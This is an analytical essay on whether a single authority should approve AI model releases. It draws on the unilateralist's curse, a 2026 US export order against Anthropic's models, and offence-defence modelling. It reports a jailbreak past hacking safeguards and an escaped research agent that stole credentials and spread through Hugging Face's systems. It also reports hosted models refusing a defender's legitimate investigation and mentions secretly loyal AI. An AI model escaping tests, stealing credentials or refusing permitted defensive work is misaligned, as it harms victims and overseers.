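None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states can exceed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws. Letting states go further protects the public if the federal office is too lenient. But if several states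 each required their own approval, they would create the reverse form of the curse. The most cautious state could stop a release for the whole country, because weights published on the internet are available in every state.

Companies have taken different positions on such a gate at different times. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill would make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic then promised changes, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

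### When every country has its own gate

Both of the open-weight releases that best fitted the pattern of the curse in 2026 came from Chinese companies, so an American licence would not have stopped either. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw this limit in 2013. They wrote that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws only creates a new unilateralist situation between nations, because the country that views an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

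How serious this is depends on which countries have a gate and whether developers can move between those countries. In the next table, there are again five developers and the release is harmful (V* = −1). Each gate makes one independent estimate, with the same typical error as a developer's.

| Who must approve | Chance of a mistaken release |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 57.8% |
| One international gate | 9.2% |
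| Two national gates, one over three developers and one over two | 10.8% |
| A national gate over three developers and none over the other two | 33.8% |
| Two national gates, and developers can use either | 16.9% |
| Five national gates, and developers can use any of them | 33.5% |

Two national release authorities are nearly as good as one international authority if each country's developers have to get approval from their own. The risk rises much more when one country has no such authority, or when developers can go to whichever authority will approve the release. Barnett raises a similar concern about limits on AI research, which researchers could escape by moving to a state that refuses to cooperate.

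National offices may also lean towards release. If the office overseeing the two developers overrates releases by 1, perhaps because its government values the prestige or income, the chance of a mistaken release under two separate gates rises from 10.8 to about 20 per cent. This is partly a problem of national interest, which the unilateralist's curse does not cover and better estimates would not fix.

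Supporters can reply that the number of countries that matter is still small. Barnett describes the United States and China as the main actors in AI development, and thinks an agreement between them could work if each brought in its allies. China may also be moving towards controls of its own. Its October proposal to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware would create a second national control on at least one dangerous capability, if officials enforced it against open-weight releases.

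They can also defend a national gate as a step towards an international one. A government that cannot stop its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation over mutual restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, and Barnett cites this as a precedent for AI. But he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, and CSIS finds that international meetings on AI have shifted their focus from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

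An agreement limited to open-weight releases would be easier to monitor than one on training. A state can hide a training run in a military data centre, but anyone can see when a company publishes weights for everyone to download. Other governments would know of a breach within hours and could impose a penalty agreed in advance. The penalty would have to deter the release, though, because governments could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them.

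## What can go wrong when one authority decides?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly acted much as a national release authority would, although it used export law rather than a review system that Congress had designed for AI. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the department barred all foreign nationals from the two models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

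### The order of 12 June

Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defending software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

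The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. An official says the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

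Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. This applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The only way to comply immediately was to shut out everyone, so Americans lost access too.

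Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on someone else's server was not an export.

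### Was there a good reason for it?

Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the jailbreak uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, and says other public models could find them too. Anthropic later tested this more fully on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic adds that the government had approved Fable's release beforehand.

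The Commerce Department's account came mainly from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau. Testifying to a House committee in July, he denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said CAISI makes such assessments for the department. Other agencies had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to.

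Other officials blamed Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complains that Anthropic was unwilling to address the government's concerns, while a source close to the company says the company never refused to fix anything. The same article reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, which is a much more serious finding than the one Anthropic described.

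Both sides had a reason to favor their own account. Anthropic was losing sales of its best model, and the officials were defending an order that had taken the model away from customers around the world. Anthropic named the models it had compared, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The department did not publish its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had better evidence.

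Many security experts sided with Anthropic. By 14 June more than 80 had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories two days later. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders and that no real risk justified it.

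On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 to its subscribers. It published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, Z.ai cited the American order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares closed 32.8 per cent higher in one day, a rise that the South China Morning Post linked to the launch and the order.

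The order gave Z.ai a good argument to use on customers. The Commerce Department had no similar power over Z.ai, and anyone in the United States could download GLM-5.2's weights while Fable 5 was unavailable. But the order cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, which was already finished, and the model did not replace Fable 5. In CAISI's tests, it was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was still selling the newer Opus 4.8.

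### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. His letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

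Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful, and the department could rely on the same powers again.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the old safeguards, which the order had treated as inadequate.

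### What carries over to a release authority

The department went from the first reported call to a worldwide shutdown in about nine hours. A vote among rival companies would probably take longer, so a single decider has an advantage in a real emergency. In June, however, that speed left little time to check the evidence. Anthropic argued during the calls on 12 June that other available models could do the same, but it reviewed Amazon's report with the government only over the next two weeks, after both models had gone offline.

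The government also gave the public very little explanation. Duncan (2026) reported on 18 June that it had still offered no official reason. That day a bipartisan group from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Lutnick whether other available models had the same capability, whether his department had tested them by the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. Without those answers, other developers could not tell whether their next models might lead to a similar order.

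The Commerce Department's controls were poorly suited to addressing the unilateralist's curse. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export restrictions have so far exempted open-weight models because nobody can control how they spread once they are published. The order therefore stopped a hosted model, which its developer could have withdrawn at any time, while open-weight releases, which cannot be reversed, went ahead in China that summer.

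A release authority set up by law could avoid some of these problems. It would examine a model before launch, so a refusal would not take away a tool that people had already built into their work. Its powers would be designed for AI, and it would not need to sort users by nationality. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The June case gives no evidence of how often such a process would reach the wrong answer.

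Even with a law, the people in charge would still face the pressure of alarming reports at short notice, often from companies with a stake in the outcome. If the law gave them emergency powers, as the SAFE AI Act would, they could act as hastily as Lutnick's department did.

### When the authority is wrong

A release authority's errors and biases affect the whole field because it can block every developer, whereas a developer that wrongly refuses to release a model can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one. In the earlier comparison of decision rules, a single decider with a steady bias that makes it overrate or underrate every release by about 1.1, slightly more than its ordinary error, would score 0.21 instead of 0.28, which is no better than five developers who each act alone.

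Defenders of a single authority can point out that courts, legislators and later officials can overturn its refusals. Lutnick lifted the June order after 18 days, while members of Congress were demanding answers and a customer was suing. But neither political pressure nor a court ruling can undo an open-weight release that the authority has approved.

Officials may also expect more blame for harm than for a missed benefit. If a model they approve helps somebody attack a hospital through a software flaw, the victims and the press will ask who approved it. But a hospital will probably never know that officials rejected a model that would have helped it find the flaw first.

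Under the same assumptions, an official who counted each unit of harm as heavily as five units of lost benefit would approve only releases that seemed worth more than about 0.9. The chance of a mistaken release at V* = −1 would fall from 15.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the chance of missing a release at V* = +1 would rise from 15.9 to 46 per cent. The average score would fall from 0.28 to 0.23.

This caution is a fault only if the public would weigh harms and benefits more evenly. When a release could cause a catastrophe, counting harm five times as heavily as benefit may be reasonable. But that weight should come from a law that people can debate, not from an official's fear for their career.

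The June order does not fit the worry about blame very well, because the missed benefits were unusually visible. Customers had been using Fable 5 for three days and noticed when it was gone. Far fewer people would complain about a refusal before launch. An authority could partly correct for this by publishing a summary of each refusal, including what the developer and independent experts thought the model would have been good for.

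### Favouritism and capture

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic when the company was already in conflict with the administration. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain about Anthropic's attitude as well as its safeguards, and one source suggests the company might resolve the matter by making officials feel less dismissed.

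There is also evidence that the order was not a punishment. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic. But Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties instead of making a request. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the department could have ended the speculation by publishing the security threat, the steps needed to resolve it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness.

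A company could also try to use an authority to hurt a competitor. Amazon had little reason to want Fable 5 taken off the market, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but a true rival could send officials the same kind of report. If the authority had to test any reported jailbreak on all comparable models before it acted, the rival would risk having its own model blocked too.

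Capture could also make an authority too lenient. Developers gain much from each approval, while the possible harm is spread over millions of people who may never hear about the decision. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to lobby the authority than the public does to monitor it. For open weights, an authority that is too lenient is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because a stricter authority cannot later recall weights that have been released.

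### The power to decide who gets access

An authority that can block a model can also bargain over who may use it. Before the June order, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would receive Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the additions damaged trust, partly because officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China.

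On 26 June, Lutnick attached to his letter a list of the organisations that could have Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes them as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to its own short list of government-approved partners. For a few days, the government had a say in which organisations could use the newest models of two leading American developers.

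Access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable to a bank, a power company or an allied country, and a government that controls access can ask for something in return. Europeans were already worried about Washington using access to AI tools for political influence, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), and the June order gave them a concrete example.

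Without a release authority, developers hold this power themselves. Anthropic chose the first 12 partners for Mythos, all of them American technology or financial firms. Reddie observes that companies in this position become gatekeepers even though their commercial interests may differ from the public's. Voters can at least replace a government, but they can judge its decisions only if they know about them. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

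Bostrom and colleagues raised a wider form of this objection in their 2013 working paper and dropped it from the 2016 version. They worried that a principle of conformity might strengthen groups that are already powerful. In the hydrogen bomb case, for example, if the staff of *The Progressive* had deferred to the governments that kept the secret, they would have left nuclear policy with the security elite whose control they wanted to challenge.

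The same thing could happen with AI standards. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. If a release authority adopted it, newer companies would have to meet a standard written by some of their largest competitors. This objection is weaker against an authority that controls only irreversible releases, since people who obey it can still criticise its decisions, build rival models and campaign to change the law. It also applies to having no authority, because the decision then belongs to the few companies rich enough to train such models.

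### What a single Western project would concentrate

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a more extreme form of centralisation, in which Western countries put all their work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) into one project. The authors' best guess is that this would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but they stress that they are very uncertain.

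Forethought argues that a single project would lack the checks that competitors provide. Rival projects employ people with the skill to notice misconduct in one another's systems and a motive to expose it. The projects also compete for customers, so they sell their best systems to many people at lower prices. A single project would also work more closely with the US government, because officials would no longer divide their attention among several companies. Forethought fears that a small group with sole access to the most advanced AI could then seize power, or secretly make the systems loyal to itself.

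Merging the Western projects would end the race between companies and leave thieves fewer targets, but these benefits do not clearly outweigh the risks of a single project. China might speed up in response, and thieves would have more reason to attack the one remaining project. Forethought adds that regulation could probably deal with the worst effects of competition between Western projects, which makes merging them less necessary.

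Much of this argument does not apply to a body that only approves releases. Several companies would still build models, employ experts and compete for customers. The body would not own any chips or models, and a company that had one model rejected could offer another. Forethought's preference for regulating several projects even supports creating such a body rather than merging the projects.

Its concern about unequal access does apply to AI. If an authority blocks a public release but lets the developer keep using the model, the developer and perhaps the government will have abilities that nobody else has. Repeated refusals could widen that gap. Reviewing powerful models before developers use them internally would reduce the gap but would also give the authority far more influence over research.

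Forethought also doubts that written rules could restrain a single project as reliably as competitors could, because a government can abandon its own rules. The same doubt applies to an approval body, as the June case shows. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence.

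### Safeguards

The five U.S. senators who criticised the administration's oversight in August (U.S. Senate, 2026) also asked it questions that could serve as a design for a better process. They asked what standards the administration used, which agencies decided, whether outside experts could take part, and how a company could see the evidence against it, reply and appeal. They also asked how officials distinguished an isolated jailbreak from a capability that created an unacceptable risk.

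Published criteria would help with that last question. The scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting scores a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily an attacker can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same things. The companies would benefit from a lenient scale, so an authority would need to set its own cut-offs. It may also need to keep some tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. It could still publish the kinds of harm it tests for and how much of each it will accept.

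A time limit would stop an authority from blocking a model by never deciding. Under the June executive order, developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release. If a legal deadline passes without a decision, the developer could release a hosted model, but open weights should stay private, as they would under a licence. Emergency orders could also expire after a week or two unless the authority published its reasons and an independent panel confirmed them. Lutnick's order lasted 18 days, until he chose to withdraw it.

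An appeal is harder to design than it seems. Suppose the authority rejects a release and the developer can ask a second reviewer, who is equally accurate, for a completely fresh decision. The developer then needs only one of two independent approvals, which brings back a small version of the unilateralist's curse. The following table compares this with other kinds of review, under the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of decision rules:

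| Type of review | Mistaken release (V* = −1) | Missed release (V* = +1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, no appeal | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.28 |
| Fresh decision after a refusal | 29.2% | 2.5% | 0.28 |
| Second estimate after a refusal, averaged with the first | 18.5% | 5.2% | 0.30 |
| Two estimates averaged in every case | 7.9% | 7.9% | 0.33 |

The fresh decision allows many good releases that had been refused, but it also lets through almost twice as many bad ones, so it brings no overall gain. Averaging the second estimate with the first works better, because the reasons for the refusal still count. Reviewing approvals as well as refusals works best. For open weights, the review of an approval must come before publication, so an approval should take effect only after a short period in which outside experts or other agencies can object.

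Outside evaluators can provide the extra estimates. If three evaluators as accurate as the authority voted on each release, the chances of a mistaken release at V* = −1 and a missed release at V* = +1 would both fall from 15.9 to 6.8 per cent. The gain would be smaller if they all relied on the same tests or on information the developer had selected. They would also need protection from the agency that hires them, which could otherwise stop using anyone who disagreed with it.

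A narrow scope would limit the damage from any remaining error or abuse. The clearest cases of the unilateralist's curse are open-weight releases of dangerous models and the publication of dangerous methods. An authority confined to these cases would have had no power over Fable 5. A different body could still order a developer to fix or suspend a hosted model, on evidence that the developer could see and challenge. Lawmakers could also forbid the release authority to choose a developer's customers, so that it could block the public release of weights but not trade access to a hosted model for political or commercial favours.

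## Does the case depend on attack being easier than defence?

The offence-defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders gain more when everybody has a capability. The unilateralist's curse can arise whichever side gains more, because it requires only that several people can each take a step alone, that the step may do more harm than good, and that they may misjudge it. No attacker is involved in one example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach and one player tells him about it, thinking that would be more fun. But a release authority, even one confined to dangerous open-weight models, could still do harm if most of the models it held back would have helped defenders more than attackers.

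For AI releases, the balance matters because it affects how many of them are harmful in the first place.

### How the balance enters the model

The true value of a release can be split into three parts:

V* = b + d − a

Here b is the general benefit, d is the harm that defenders prevent with the model, and a is the harm that attackers cause with it. Suppose b = 0.5, d = 1 and a = 2, so V* = −0.5. If defenders learned to prevent twice as much harm, V* would rise to +0.5 and publishing would be right, even though attackers would cause as much harm as before.

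A large b can also outweigh an advantage for attackers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

If a release has a true value of −1, at least one of five developers who each act alone will publish it 57.8 per cent of the time, however strong defenders are in general. But a shift towards defence makes such releases rarer. The earlier comparison of decision rules assumed that the true values of possible releases average zero. The next table also shows the results for averages of −1 and 1, with everything else unchanged.

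| | Average −1 | Average 0 | Average +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of releases that are harmful | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| Score: never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score: always release | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Score: five actors, each acting alone | −0.22 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
| Score: one decider | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Score: five actors using the best threshold | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| Score: majority vote of five | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

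When the average release is worth +1, a single decider does worse than five developers who each act alone, and slightly worse than a rule of releasing everything. Of 100 possible releases, 16 would be harmful. The five developers would publish about 13 of these and the decider only about 5, but the decider would also stop 13 of the 84 good ones. If it knew that most releases were good, it could refuse only those it rated below −1, which would raise its score to 1.03, the same as for the five developers.

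Delay also loses more value when defenders have the advantage. The average good release is worth about 1.3 if the average for all releases is +1, compared with 0.8 if it is zero. If the delay from a review reduced every release's value by a tenth, the single decider's score would fall from 0.98 to 0.88.

The curse still does some harm in this world, since a vote or a threshold rule scores higher than five developers acting alone. Each developer should hold back unless its own estimate is above about 0.7. This margin is lower than the 1.1 that suits a world where good and bad releases are equally common, but still well above zero.

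### The dispute of July 2026

Microsoft published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026. Its signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because attackers can breach these models and the models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They say that many independent teams can examine an open model and repair its faults.

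Dario Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

The signatories wrote only that open models broaden defensive capability, which can be true even if attackers gain more. But their security argument depends on attackers not gaining more than defenders. If a release gives both sides the same model and attackers make better use of it, the release can do more harm than good.

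Amodei's main example was biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

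Experts disagree more about cybersecurity. Zhang argues that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against every route. Defenders also can't fully trust today's AI tools in the systems attackers are most likely to target. He cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought the balance might favour attackers, at least in the short term.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues instead that defenders have the advantage. They far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before they release it. He adds that skilled attackers have less reason to adopt AI quickly because they can already get into any organisation they want. He also points out that although attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years, they have not transformed their operations.

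These two views may describe different defenders. A software company can search its code for flaws before anyone else sees it, but a hospital that uses the software must wait for a fix and then install it. During October's wave of disclosures, Lambert noted reports that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. He took this as a sign that the system was working, but the strain also suggests that finding flaws faster doesn't protect anyone until other people have fixed them and installed the fixes.

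Amodei wants mandatory testing before release to settle such questions for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. Without China, companies elsewhere might hold back a model that failed the tests while a Chinese company published a similar one.

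Tests of a model's abilities are more useful for release decisions about biology than about cybersecurity. If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, there is already a strong reason to keep its weights private, because vaccines are slow to produce. A model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. The value of releasing it depends on how fast each side adopts it and how fast defenders install fixes, which tests of the model cannot measure.

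### The breach at Hugging Face

The incident that best supports the letter had become public eight days earlier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines. The agent then stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened. It first tried frontier models hosted by other companies, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the hosts' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work.

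The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company. Supporters of open models quickly began citing the case, and The Next Web calls it the founding story of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July with 37 members.

The breach shows that safeguards on hosted models can hinder a defender in an emergency. It shows much less about what attackers gain from open weights, because the attacker was not using them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack mainly to one of the company's unreleased research models, which had escaped from a test OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

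The programmer antirez cites the incident to argue that the first serious AI accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory, and that open weights are the mildest of the risks. But one incident isn't enough to rank those risks. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

The case is also weak evidence for publishing the strongest models. GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough to analyse a log, so Hugging Face did not need the weights of a frontier model. Hugging Face also had the computers and staff to run GLM-5.2. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, as Commey points out, so many smaller defenders could not run it.

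Better access to hosted models could have solved part of the problem, and OpenAI (2026) later let Hugging Face into its programme for trusted defenders. But hosted access would not have kept the stolen credentials inside the company during the investigation, as running a model locally does. Hugging Face recommends having a suitable model tested and ready before an attack, and says explicitly that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

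### Who finds a substitute first

The breach was a case in which restrictions held up a defender but not the attacker. Commey's welfare model examines when this would be true in general. A laboratory already has a model that both sides could use, and a planner who wants the best for society chooses one of four release policies:

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of settings where it is best |
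|---|---|---|
| Controlled access, through hosting or another restricted route | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Only the differences between the welfare figures matter. The model has three groups of users: sophisticated adversaries, defenders, and opportunistic attackers who would rarely get such a capability without a public release. Sophisticated adversaries can strip out safeguards, but in the baseline safeguards still deter 62 per cent of casual misuse, which helps to explain why the third policy does so much better than the fourth.

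If the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute. They might build one, steal one or wait for a rival's release. Adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. The side with the higher rate tends to get the capability first, so withholding gives adversaries more time with it than defenders, on average, exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. This holds even if later years count for less.

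A worked comparison shows what this means for a release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model would add q to the group's capability, immediate release raises its expected capability at that time by:

q · e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, the model is more useful to adversaries (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95), but adversaries would also find a substitute faster without the release (λ_S = 0.95 per year, compared with λ_D = 0.70). Three months after an immediate release, adversaries' expected capability is 0.87 higher than it would have been without the release, and defenders' is 0.80 higher. These gains fall to 0.43 and 0.47 after a year, and to 0.16 and 0.23 after two years. Defenders gain more from about seven months onwards, because more of them would still have been without a substitute.

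The offence-defence balance determines how much harm those gains cause or prevent. At one year, defenders gain about 11 per cent more than adversaries. If a unit of capability did 20 per cent more harm in an adversary's hands than it prevented in a defender's, the release would do more harm than good at that point, even though adversaries find substitutes faster. Opportunistic attackers make the result worse because they gain nearly the full value of a model they could not otherwise have got.

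The result also changes if defenders are quicker than adversaries. In Commey's example, both groups would find the model equally useful, but λ_S is 0.2 and λ_D is 1.5. After a year, the release has added 0.82 to the adversaries' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'.

Each of the four policies is best somewhere in the range of values that Commey tests. Minimal restrictions are best when there is very little casual misuse, and safeguarded open weights when there is a moderate amount. As casual misuse increases, giving defenders a head start becomes better. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

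The percentages in the table are shares of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and Commey warns against reading them as probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of cases when he narrows the ranges and 32.3 per cent when he widens them. He also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each side takes to find a substitute and how many attackers only a public release would enable.

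Commey's planner makes one decision with known inputs, so the unilateralist's curse does not arise in his model. Real developers have to guess the inputs, so two well-meaning laboratories could use his equations and reach opposite conclusions. The one that concluded in favour of open weights would publish its weights.

### What remains if defenders have the advantage

Even if defenders have the advantage on average, a harmful release is just as hard to undo, so a capability that developers understand poorly still calls for extra care. Defenders may also need time before their advantage takes effect, so a release that would be harmless next year can do damage today.

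Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a reason not to act in advance. The author estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, and he expects that lead to give some warning. He also expects hacking or bioterrorism to cause a small disaster before a large one, and governments to impose a ban quickly after the small one. But a ban would not recall the weights that had made the small disaster possible. He also admits that bioterrorism is so rare that AI could go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous without anyone attempting an attack in between.

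Biology is therefore the clearest exception to defenders' general advantage. The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The figure is very uncertain, and much stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from models at that level of ability.

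The author still thinks that such releases would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the models to reduce the even larger risk of an AI takeover. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models available at the time. If so, the benefit would be smaller. The author nevertheless calls such a release a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party makes the decision. Somebody can therefore believe that V* is positive and still object to one company deciding alone.

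A general presumption against releasing open weights is not justified if defence is easier than attack. When possible releases have an average value of +1, refusing all of them loses nearly all of that value, and refusing whenever there is doubt loses a good part of it. An authority would then have to allow releases by default and intervene only where there was specific evidence that a model gave attackers an advantage, as it might by helping them make viruses.

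## Can developers lift the curse by consulting and deferring to one another?

If a release authority intervened only on specific evidence, developers would still make most release decisions themselves. They could try to stop the most optimistic among them from deciding for everyone, without waiting for a law. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which somebody who acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to lift the curse. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, people can expect the curse to cause neither too many actions nor too few.

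The principle is milder than its name suggests, because people can still disagree with the majority and sometimes act alone. It also applies to vetoes, so a member of a committee that needs unanimous consent should be slower to withhold consent.

### Three ways to conform

Developers can start by sharing their test results and reasoning, hoping to resolve their disagreement. Even limited consultation helps in the model used so far. Suppose five developers consider a release with V* = −1. Each averages its own estimate with that of an equally accurate outside evaluator, and publishes if the average is above zero.

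| What each developer relies on | Chance of a mistaken release |
|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 57.8% |
| Its own estimate and that of a separate evaluator | 34% |
| Its own estimate and that of an evaluator all five share | 24% |
| The average of all five developers' estimates | 1.3% |

A shared evaluator prevents more mistakes than five separate ones because it brings the developers' estimates closer together, so the highest estimate is less extreme. The developers would still miss only about 0.4 per cent of releases with V* = +1. But a shared evaluator who overrates a release misleads all five developers.

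Talking does not always produce agreement. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the group think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one still disagrees after hearing their arguments and acts on his own estimate by mentioning the discovery at a conference.

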